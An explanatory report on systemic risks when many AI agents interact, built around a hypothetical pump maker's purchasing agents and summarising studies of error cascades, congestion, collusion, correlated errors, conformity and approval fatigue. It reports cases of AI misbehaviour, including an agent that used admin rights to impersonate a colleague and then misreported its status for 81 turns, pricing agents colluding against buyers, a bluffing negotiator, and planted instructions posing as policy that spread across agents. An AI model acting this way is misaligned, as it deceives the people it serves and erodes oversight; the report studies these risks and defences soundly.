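# Systemic risks when many AI agents work together: cascading failures, congestion, collusion and approval fatigue

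## What makes the risks of many interacting AI agents different from those of one agent?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the result. A multi-agent deployment is two or more agents, run by one or more organisations, whose outputs or actions affect one another. Some failures appear only in such deployments or become much worse there. Errors spread from one agent to the next, shared services overload, and agents sometimes cooperate in ways that harm outsiders. The people in charge may also end up approving agents' actions without reading them.

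The connection between two agents can be slight. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count as a connection any channel through which one agent affects what another does or knows, such as a message or a file that both read and edit. Two running copies of the same agent also count as two agents, because each works from its own context.

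### A purchasing department run by agents

A hypothetical company makes garden pumps and buys motors, seals and packaging from forty suppliers. Each morning, the production plan goes to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents. The orchestrator delegates to four subagents. One extracts the supplier, quantity and price from incoming invoices, another asks suppliers about stock and prices, a third places orders, and the last prepares payments.

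A tool call is an agent's request to run a command or use a service. Looking up today's motor price on a supplier's website takes one tool call, and submitting the order takes another. The invoice agent makes a handoff when it passes its figures to the payment agent. The purchasing manager must agree before any money leaves the account. This stop is an approval gate, and the manager is the reviewer.

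Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that subagents in this layout generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad division of work by the orchestrator affects everything downstream. The pump company's ordering agent receives an instruction to buy 4,000 motors by Friday but never sees the production plan, which calls for 400.

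The system may also be larger than the company thinks. If a supplier uses its own agent to answer queries, the deployment includes an agent that the company neither configured nor monitors. Reid and colleagues report that something close to this already happens at Walmart, where agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with suppliers within set limits, although people still negotiate on the suppliers' behalf. They sort deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share.

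In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe multi-agent coordination by design as "rare". Organisations have several agents but seldom connect them deliberately. Coding tools are the main exception, since commercial products now start worker agents to handle parts of a programming task in parallel. This is an informed impression from consultations with industry representatives, ten of whom they thank by name, and not the result of a survey. Even when organisations don't connect their agents, those that serve different employees can interact unplanned through a shared calendar, document or codebase.

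### Why tests of each agent alone miss some failures

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole financial system or market. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) keep that sense of scale by reserving the term for harm that could reach a large part of society. A pump maker's purchasing department will not cause harm on that scale by itself, but it shares the structure of a financial crisis, in which trouble spreads because the parts depend on one another. In this structural sense, a risk is systemic when it arises from dependence between parts and testing each part alone will not reveal it.

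The simplest reason is that when one agent is tested alone, the tester chooses its inputs, but in operation they come from other agents. Suppose the company gives the ordering agent a thousand correct quantities and it passes the test by placing a thousand correct orders. If another agent later turns 400 into 4,000, the ordering agent will order 4,000, because it still orders whatever quantity it receives.

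The risk from several agents also depends on how often they fail together, which testing each agent alone doesn't measure. Suppose the invoice agent and the payment agent both check for fraud, and each misses 2% of fraudulent invoices when tested alone. If their misses are independent, both agents miss 0.04% of fraudulent invoices (0.02 × 0.02), or 4 in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same invoices, 2% get past both, or 200 in 10,000. The separate tests give identical results in both cases.

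A group of agents can fail even when no agent makes a mistake. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenarios, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Either move works if everyone makes it, so each model would pass a test against its own rulebook. The experiment was small, it used models that are now old, and the researchers chose conventions they knew would clash. It shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

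### Is a collection of safe agents a safe collection?

The Gradient Institute, the Australian research body that produced both reports by Reid and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

Reid and colleagues give several reasons why the risks differ. Possible outcomes multiply as agents interact. If four subagents can each produce ten different outputs, testing them separately covers 40 cases, but together they can produce 10,000 combinations. Each agent has only part of the information and is poor at judging whether another agent's work is reliable. Agents also adapt to one another, so a pattern that held for weeks can break down, and an early misunderstanding can shape everything that follows.

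The claim denies only that one thing guarantees another, so a single counterexample is enough to prove it, and the driving experiment provides one. It does not establish that many agents are usually more dangerous than one. Reid and colleagues themselves note that several agents can correct individual errors by voting on an answer or averaging their outputs. Hammond and colleagues leave out the benefits of multi-agent systems almost entirely, which matters when reading their long list of dangers.

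The ordering agent was arguably unsafe on its own, because a safe agent would have queried an order for ten times the usual number of motors. Better tests of single agents, with deliberately bad inputs, would catch many such defects. But in cases like that of the two drivers, an agent's safety also depends on the agents around it. Whether one car can safely move left depends on what the other car does, so no amount of testing one car will settle it.

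How much this matters depends on how tightly the agents are coupled. Reid and colleagues looked at customer-facing systems in 2026. In many of them, a routing agent passes a query once, with its full context, to a specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time. They see little room for interaction failures in such systems. The pump company has more reason to worry, because its agents run at the same time and act on each other's figures.

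The claim has spread quickly, but repeating it adds little evidence. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of published AI risks, has an entry on agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous", which follows the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues almost point by point. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also cites Hammond and colleagues, and makes the stronger claim that collusion, cascading failures and information leakage "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This is too strong as a general rule, because in the fraud example the separate tests could not determine the joint failure rate but did show that it was at most 2%.

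The underlying problem is older than language-model agents. Hammond and colleagues point to power blackouts and to flash crashes, in which market prices collapse within minutes. One difference with language-model agents, according to Reid and colleagues in 2026, is speed, since a failure can spread through the system before a person can step in. The other large difference is copying. A company can start hundreds of agents from one specification, and a flaw in it then appears in all of them, unlike in a workforce of separate people.

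### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues give the most detailed account of these dangers in the first technical report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. They sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how much the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to act together. For example, two of the pump company's agents might each reorder the same motors, leaving the warehouse with double the stock. Conflict, in the report's broad sense, occurs when agents' objectives partly differ and they reach an outcome in which at least one of them could have done better without making any other worse off. One of the report's examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one, which benefits only its user. Collusion is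 cooperation where people wanted competition, as when suppliers' pricing agents keep motor prices high at the pump company's expense.

Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

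They also identify seven risk factors, which are conditions that make the three failure modes more likely. The right-hand column below applies each one to the pump company.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hold different information | A supplier's agent has the true stock level and the company's agent does not |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group's behaviour | One misread price reaches every agent that uses the same price file |
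| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of users and developers, favours undesirable behaviour | The company keeps whichever negotiating agent wins discounts, including one that bluffs |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two buyers' agents respond to each other's orders by ordering more |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or make harmful ones | A supplier's agent cannot guarantee delivery, so the company orders twice |
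| Emergent agency | A group shows goals or abilities that no member has | Agents with narrow permissions together complete a purchase that none could make alone |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction opens new routes of attack | A forged invoice contains instructions that one agent passes to the next |

The categories overlap, and the authors do not claim that the list is complete. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the report and said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged (*New Report*). The taxonomy therefore began largely as a forecast, backed by small experiments and cases from older technology.

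### Where cascades, congestion, collusion and approval fatigue fit

A cascading failure starts in one component and causes failures in others that depend on it. In a factory example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and a procurement agent then pays extra to rush in materials for 105,000 units. Cascades belong under network effects, where Hammond and colleagues discuss how errors propagate, rather than under the three failure modes, which describe agents that pursue their objectives competently.

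Congestion is the loss of performance when agents demand more of a shared resource than it can serve. If a supplier's price service handles 100 requests a minute and each buying agent sends 30, the service can answer three agents, but a fourth pushes it over its limit. The taxonomy has no separate category for congestion, and where it fits depends on who owns the agents. Between rival buyers it is conflict, and Hammond and colleagues list web services among the common resources that agents could exhaust. If all four agents work for the pump company towards one goal, the same overload is miscoordination. The company could fix it by scheduling the agents' requests, whereas rivals would probably need a limit that someone else enforces.

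Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the arrangement, with or without an explicit agreement. It is the only one of the four risks that is itself a failure mode in the taxonomy. Agents may learn to collude without being told to, because it benefits them. Collusion can also happen inside one company, for instance if an agent that checks orders starts approving whatever the ordering agent produces.

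Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. It is a failure of human oversight, and it may occur even when the agents are working well. The fault lies less with the reviewers than with an arrangement that gives them too much to review. Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and one busy agent can wear out a reviewer. Their report discusses human oversight mainly as a remedy. Reid and colleagues (2026) do include the problem, which they call "oversight saturation". They list it among failures of governance, separately from failures between agents, and warn that it can be present long before any harmful action gets through.

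Approval fatigue still belongs with the other three risks because every part of the pump company's system sends requests to the same manager, which makes the manager a shared resource too. If the company doubles the number of agents, the requests may well double, but the manager will have no more hours in the day to review them. A trial in which the manager carefully checks ten payments on a quiet morning would not reveal the problem, because the manager checks less carefully as the agents send more requests.

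## How does one agent's mistake spread to the others?

A mistake spreads when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Suppose a supplier emails the pump company that it will stop making one of its seals in blue. The agent that asks suppliers about stock misreads the email and writes "seal discontinued" in the agents' shared notes on suppliers. The ordering agent reads the note but not the email, and orders a more expensive seal from another firm. The payment agent then prepares a deposit. The next morning the orchestrator finds that the note, the order and the deposit agree, though all three stem from the same misread email, and it tells the other agents to plan around the new seal.

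In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that an agent has adopted an error if its output asserts the error, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without it. The ordering agent has therefore adopted the error even if its order never mentions a discontinued seal, and a search for the original wording would miss many cases like this. An agent that repeats the note in order to reject it has not adopted the error. They call it a false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the error passes a set threshold and stays above it for several rounds.

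### Where errors enter and how they survive

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) retells a run in which a false assumption lasted to the end. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing done. Only one agent was at fault, but any other agent that relied on its status reports would have waited too.

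Wang and colleagues also traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, those figures correspond to an error around step 9 and a visible failure more than 30 steps later. In 37 of the 88 runs where human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake, the first fault came before that mistake.

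The agents often had enough information to notice the error. In 72% of the failed runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. Restoring an earlier state would often not have helped either, because in 56 of the 95 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

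A language model, Claude, annotated the runs behind these figures. It read each run once and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the records. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out any run in which an agent caught an error and the task succeeded. The 88% therefore does not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general.

Groups of agents can also fail without an error spreading between them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs into 14 types. In Xie and colleagues' summary, these types fall under poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification of the result, and vague instructions and weak delegation are recurring causes. Some failures have nothing to do with the agents' reasoning. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 runs of one system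 and found that in 26 of them, a model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### The arithmetic of long chains

If steps fail independently, a long chain of agents is likely to have at least one failure even when each step is reliable. When each step works 99% of the time, the probability that all 100 steps in a chain work is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 95% per step, the probability falls to 36% after only 20 steps.

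But that calculation holds only if every mistake is fatal and no later step repairs it. Suppose each step introduces an error 1% of the time but repairs an existing error 10% of the time. The share of wrong results then rises only until new errors and repairs balance, at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. Each check misses nine errors in ten, but repeating it at every step raises the success rate after 100 steps from 37% to about 91%.

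The result also depends on the steps failing independently. If all 100 steps failed on the same 1% of tasks, as copies of one model might, 99% of tasks would succeed.

The sum can also be too optimistic because it treats a task as one line of work with one result. An error in a shared file can enter many lines of work at once. The misread email, for example, would affect every product that uses the seal. To see when that happens, we need to know how many agents read each output, as well as how often each agent is wrong.

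### When one error becomes many

We can model the agents as a directed graph, with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the second receives the first one's output. Suppose each agent's output reaches three others, and each of those adopts an error 40% of the time. An agent with the error then passes it to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 others on average. Those pass it to 1.44 more, and the tenth generation adds about six. If the adoption rate drops to 30%, each agent passes the error to only 0.9 others, and it reaches an average of ten agents, including the first, before it dies out. Epidemiologists use the same threshold, an average of one new infection per case, to tell whether a disease will spread or die out.

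These are averages, and individual errors vary widely. Even at 40%, there is a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) that none of the first three agents adopts the error. In a very large group, about 56% of single errors would die out by chance, even though errors spread on average. A company that plants one test error and sees it disappear has therefore learned little about whether errors tend to spread in its system.

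Xie and colleagues use a fuller version of this model, in which agents can also drop an error that they have adopted. They write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i holds the error in round t, and update it like this:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

Here δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it in a given round, for instance because it checks a source, and β is the chance that one upstream agent with the error passes it on in a round. The product runs over all the agents j whose output agent i reads. The first term of the sum is the chance that agent i already had the error and keeps it, and the second is the chance that it newly adopts the error. An agent is more likely to adopt the error if it reads several agents that have it. If β is 0.4, an agent that reads one such agent adopts the error 40% of the time, and an agent that reads two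 adopts it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

While few agents hold the error, the formula simplifies. Each round multiplies the amount of error by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). The table A records who reads whom, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the network can keep multiplying a signal round after round. If every agent reads exactly three others, ρ(A) is 3. The error grows when the multiplier exceeds one, which is the same as

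βρ(A) > δ.

With β at 0.4, ρ(A) at 3 and δ at 1, the multiplier is 1.2, as in the simple example. Setting δ to 1 means that agents forget the error after each round unless another agent passes it to them again. The error grows faster when agents have memory or shared files that preserve it. If they drop the error only half the time (δ = 0.5), the multiplier rises to 1.7, and β must fall below about 0.17 before the error stops growing.

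The criterion covers how errors multiply in networks with loops, so it doesn't rule out an error passing down a one-way chain. No message in such a chain returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the criterion predicts no growth, but an error can still reach the last agent. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to a chain of five agents, they estimated β at 0.92, which would give an error about a 72% chance of reaching the fifth agent in a single pass (0.92^4). A company whose agents form a simple line can therefore satisfy the criterion and still end up with the wrong seal.

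The fit is also limited because it used five agents and 20 trials for each network shape, and the "error" was a meaningless codeword. It therefore measured how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they accept a false claim. A further fit, to records of simulated attacks in which the planted text did carry meaning, was less close. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

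### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how a meaningful error spreads by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. They then counted how many agents adopted the error. They ran the test in six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with three or four agents in each.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up with the error. In the sixth, LangChain, 89% of agents did on average. Some groups included an agent to review the work, but this did not reliably stop the spread. The shape of the network mainly affected how fast errors spread. They moved one agent at a time along chains, reached everyone at once when a central agent adopted them, and reached the whole group within three steps when all agents shared one conversation.

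Where the error started made a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks in which a central agent directs several workers, as the orchestrator does at the pump company. When the error started with the central agent, it infected 100% of the group in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This suggests that a wrong instruction from the pump company's orchestrator would do far more damage than a wrong report from one of its subagents, unless the orchestrator accepts the report and passes it on.

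The 100% figure comes from groups of only three or four agents, all of which adopted the notice. The researchers also put the notice where agents expect to find reliable instructions, so the agents had little reason to question it. The experiment shows that these groups don't correct a trusted error by themselves, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary mistakes spread through a whole group.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average, compared with 3.9 at step 6. But this measure counts the work contaminated before the intervention, which rises with any delay, so it shows that there is more to clean up later, not that each piece is harder to correct.

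### Tracing claims from message to message

Xie and colleagues then built a defence that sits between the agents and inspects each message on its way. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model splits the message into single claims, such as "the supplier has discontinued the seal".
2. The software compares each claim with a record of claims that it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and stops those that contradict it.
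3. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts go through different amounts of checking, depending on the mode. The fast mode forwards them with a label that marks them as uncertain. The balanced mode checks them only if they come from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all.
4. If a message contains a claim that the software has rejected, the message goes back to its sender with the contrary evidence and a request to rewrite it. The number of attempts is limited, so that a dispute cannot block the work forever.

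The researchers tested the defence against planted claims in three of the frameworks. They compared it with telling each agent to check its own output, with a guard called AGrail that inspects whole messages, and with a guard that controls which agent may pass work to which. The table gives averages across the frameworks and types of attack.

| Defence | Final result free of the error | Result both usable and free of the error | Tokens per such result |
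|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Guard on whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard on routes between agents | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim tracing, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracing, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracing, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Tokens, the units of text that a model processes, largely determine the cost. The strict mode uses almost three times as many as the fast mode for a gain of five percentage points. The two rival guards score fairly well in the first column but poorly in the second, because they often prevented the error by stopping the work altogether.

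The paper's main claim is that the defence prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs. That figure is an average for the fast mode, and results in some individual settings were much worse. In LangGraph, the fast mode blocked only 58% of false claims presented as company policy. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company would have to supply its own, and keeping it correct may be most of the work for a question such as whether a supplier still makes a seal.

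In a further test, Xie and colleagues found that noticing an error did little to keep it out of the final results. When they kept the checks but removed the power to block or send back messages, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Similarly, in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, warnings appeared but nobody removed the error.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's behaviour

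In the graph model, every agent is equally likely to pass on an error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure each agent separately and combine the measurements. They call their method REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

REPA runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and keeps everything else the same. Another language model compares the two runs and scores how far each agent's input and output have changed. It scores four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. From many such pairs, REPA estimates how errors from earlier agents combine in an agent's input, and how much of that combined error the agent passes on in its output. It then multiplies these effects along the paths of the workflow to predict the change in the final answer.

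Suppose there is only one kind of error, and three agents in a row pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2 times the error they receive. The final answer then contains 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.54 times the original error, so the chain reduces the error even though the last agent increases it. If the same error also reaches the final answer by a second route that passes on 0.6 times the original, the total is 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14. The workflow then amplifies an error that either route alone would have reduced. REPA does the same calculation with tables instead of single numbers, because one kind of error can turn into another.

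Yu and colleagues tested whether REPA could rank experimental conditions by how strongly the final answer responded to an error. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents, with three sizes of the Qwen model and six ways of connecting the agents. REPA's average correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original error without using data from the agents in between, averaged 0.47. In a wider test over ten settings, REPA averaged 0.81, with results from 0.50 to 0.93. Seven of the settings were subject areas such as DNA and blockchain, and three were sets of questions that need several documents.

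REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the effect. On HotpotQA, where each type of change is measured from 0 to 1, its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. On photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but missed the size of the change by 0.39 on average. A company could use such a method to find out which of two designs is more sensitive to errors, but not to reliably predict how many wrong orders to expect.

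Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring for these predictions was also not fully blind. The model that scored the changes was given information about the inserted error and told not to treat it as evidence. The researchers later checked this model against two others under a different procedure, but they say this check does not validate the earlier scores.

The method did help find faults. When the researchers switched off one agent's function, REPA identified the broken agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. The difference arises because an agent downstream of a fault can look worse than the faulty one. At the pump company, people would notice the ordering agent's strange purchases before they noticed the note in the stock file.

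### Chains in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors shrank, unlike the planted notice, which had spread. They had chains of two or three models answer questions in turn on ten topics, from the Roman Empire to vaccines, and ran 250 chains of each length. Each model saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1, using reference facts and a model as judge, with higher scores meaning more unsupported or false content.

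The score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse.

The error score fell partly because the answers contained fewer claims, not only because agents corrected mistakes. The later agents deleted 11% of the claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4% that had been true. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains.

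The choice of models also explains part of the result. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and that LLaMA-3-70B always went last in the three-agent chains. LLaMA's overall score and the last position's score are both 0.272. A fall in scores along the chain could therefore mean that agents correct one another, or just that a more careful model went last.

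Jamshidi and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which they changed the order of the models. It helps to separate the effect of the last model from the benefit of seeing earlier answers. The final score ranged from 0.263 with LLaMA last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last, so the last model matters a good deal. But GPT-5.3 did better when it answered after the other two models (0.326 or 0.338) than when it answered first (about 0.418), which suggests that some of the improvement came from having earlier answers to work from.

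Even if each agent removes some of the error it receives, adding agents would not bring errors down to zero. Jamshidi and colleagues model this with a formula in which each agent keeps a fraction of the previous error and adds some of its own. If each agent keeps 60% of the error and adds 0.10, the error approaches 0.25 as the chain grows. These numbers are only an illustration, and the researchers leave estimating the real ones to later work.

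### What decides between growth and shrinkage

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Xie and colleagues counted how many agents adopted one specific error, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged the amount of error in each answer. The first measure can rise while the second falls in the same run. For example, a chain of agents may remove most of the mistakes from a report but still carry one of them into every version.

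The experiments also gave the agents very different chances to notice an error. A model can use what it learned in training to correct a wrong statement about photosynthesis, but it won't have learned there whether a particular supplier still makes a particular seal. The ordering agent could find out only by checking the email or asking the supplier, and its task doesn't call for either. The agents in the shrinking chains could see the original question, and their whole task was to produce a better answer.

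Yu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an error does less damage when some agents still have the correct information. When they put an error into the input that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. In one network where all the agents exchanged messages, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. When they gave the error to only one agent and the others still had the correct version, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

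An error's wording also affects how far it spreads. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message, it almost never reached the final product, except in one setting, where it did in 47% of runs. When they presented similar claims as company policy or as an urgent security fix, the claims reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. In terms of their model, an official tone raises β. Ordinary errors can acquire this tone without an attacker, for example when one agent writes a guess into a shared file and the next agent reads it as settled fact.

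In the sixth framework, CrewAI, the same attacks succeeded only 32% to 52% of the time. CrewAI has a central agent and workers, like LangGraph, where almost every attack succeeded. Which agents talk to each other therefore determines less of the outcome than the model suggests, and much of the rest must depend on how each framework passes on and endorses messages.

The pump company would probably benefit most from passing the supplier's email along with the note. The ordering agent could then check the note against the email, and a fixed format for handoffs could require a source for every claim. In many failed runs, agents had access to the evidence but didn't use it, so some agent must also be assigned to make the comparison and have the power to stop the order. Each check takes time and adds calls to services that may already be busy. It also works only if the checking agent doesn't misread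 the email in the same way as the first agent.

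## Why do several agents often make the same mistake at once?

The pump company could ask five agents instead of one to read the supplier's email, and act on the majority's reading. If one agent misreads it, the other four should outvote it. This protects the company well if the agents err independently, but in experiments language models often make the same mistakes.

### What a vote of five is worth

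Suppose five agents read an email and decide by majority vote. Each is correct 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are right. The chance of exactly three is about 20% (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²), of exactly four 41%, and of all five 33%, which adds up to 94%. Out of 100 emails, a single agent would get about 20 wrong, and the majority would get about six wrong.

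Now suppose that all five agents share one judgement in 60% of cases, perhaps because the same phrase misleads them all, and judge independently in the other 40%. In the shared cases, the vote is no more accurate than one agent, so the vote's overall accuracy falls to about 86% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 94%).

Shared judgements reduce the value of unanimous answers even more. If the agents are independent, all five are wrong in only 0.03% of cases, so a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. With the shared judgements, all five are wrong in 12% of cases and a unanimous answer is right only 84% of the time, so a manager learns little more from five agents agreeing than from one agent's answer.

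Researchers often express this loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who always err together. In the example ρ is 0.6, so the five agents have about 1.5 effective votes. Adding more agents would hardly raise that number, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 1.7. The formula describes how much the voters' average error varies but doesn't predict how often the majority is right. The five agents in the example still beat one agent by six percentage points.

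### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. The study used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). For each pair of models, it compared answers only on the questions that both got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

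On Helm, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had nine wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. The 60% is a share of the questions both models missed, not of all cases as in the example above.

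Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also did, even when different companies built them. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from the same company, while on Hugging Face a shared company or architecture made a larger difference. When a Google model and one from the firm Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

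Some of this agreement may come from the test itself. Test writers try to make at least one wrong option tempting, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. If the answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on an answer that counts as an error. But tempting wrong answers also occur outside tests, where they make a vote among agents fail in the same way.

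*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right.

### When agents follow the majority

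The models in these tests never saw each other's answers, so their shared errors must come from what the models have in common, such as training data and methods, or from the questions. Agents that work together can also make the same mistake through conformity, when an agent drops its own answer for the one that most others seem to hold. Reid and colleagues list the two as separate failure modes, monoculture collapse and conformity bias. Hiding the agents' answers from one another can prevent conformity but does not correct a misunderstanding that they all started with.

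In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted a psychology experiment from the 1950s in which people gave wrong answers to easy questions after hearing a group do so. They took factual questions that a model answered correctly by itself and asked each one again after up to nine scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. The model followed larger groups more often, especially on questions where it had been unsure. When the participants gave different answers at random, the model's accuracy barely changed, which suggests that their agreement caused the effect.

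In a larger experiment, Weng, Chen and Wang (*Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, 2025) put one model in a group with six scripted agents and gave it 3,299 reasoning questions. When the six agents gave a wrong answer, five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, failed an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The failure rate rose to 31.3% if the agents had built up trust by answering correctly in earlier rounds. It was highest, at 47.2%, when the agents had been wrong in earlier rounds and now gave the right answer. The paper counts this last result as conformity too, although the models were rejecting the majority's answer.

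An agent is sometimes right to follow a majority. Suppose an agent that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions faces six equally good agents that all disagree with it. If the six judged independently, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that they are right. If five of them copied the sixth, the odds are even, because the six answers reflect only one agent's judgment. The agent sees the same six answers in both cases, so it needs to know how the others reached them.

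The models in these experiments distinguished somewhat between right and wrong majorities. Qwen2-72B, for example, corrected 56% of its wrong answers when all six agents were right, and gave up 29% of its correct answers when all six were wrong.

An agent's written reasoning may not reveal that it copied another agent's answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer right after reading the others' answers, before they could write any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their minds, 65% in one model and about half in two others already gave their new answer at this point. When agents reconsidered alone, the figures were 13% to 35%. So in many cases, the agent appears to have switched before it wrote its reasons.

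Agents can also keep conforming to an agent that has been removed. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated a hiring panel and instructed one agent to score applicants according to gender and ethnic stereotypes. The bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the researchers removed the first one. A company that replaces a faulty agent may therefore also need to clear the discussion that the other agents have read.

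### Blind votes, dissenters and shorter histories

The simplest remedy for conformity is a blind vote, in which every agent answers before seeing any other answer. Batra and colleagues compared debate among three agents with a control in which agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. Debate increased the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Compared with a majority vote on the agents' first answers, debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point in two models and by less in the third. All three models were small, and each group used copies of a single model, so the results may not carry over to larger models or mixed groups.

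In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a separate verification vote corrected errors when it took place before the debate but had no effect afterwards. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous, so the verifiers had no disagreement to work with. If the pump company wants several agents to judge a suspicious invoice, it should collect their verdicts before any of them writes in the shared notes.

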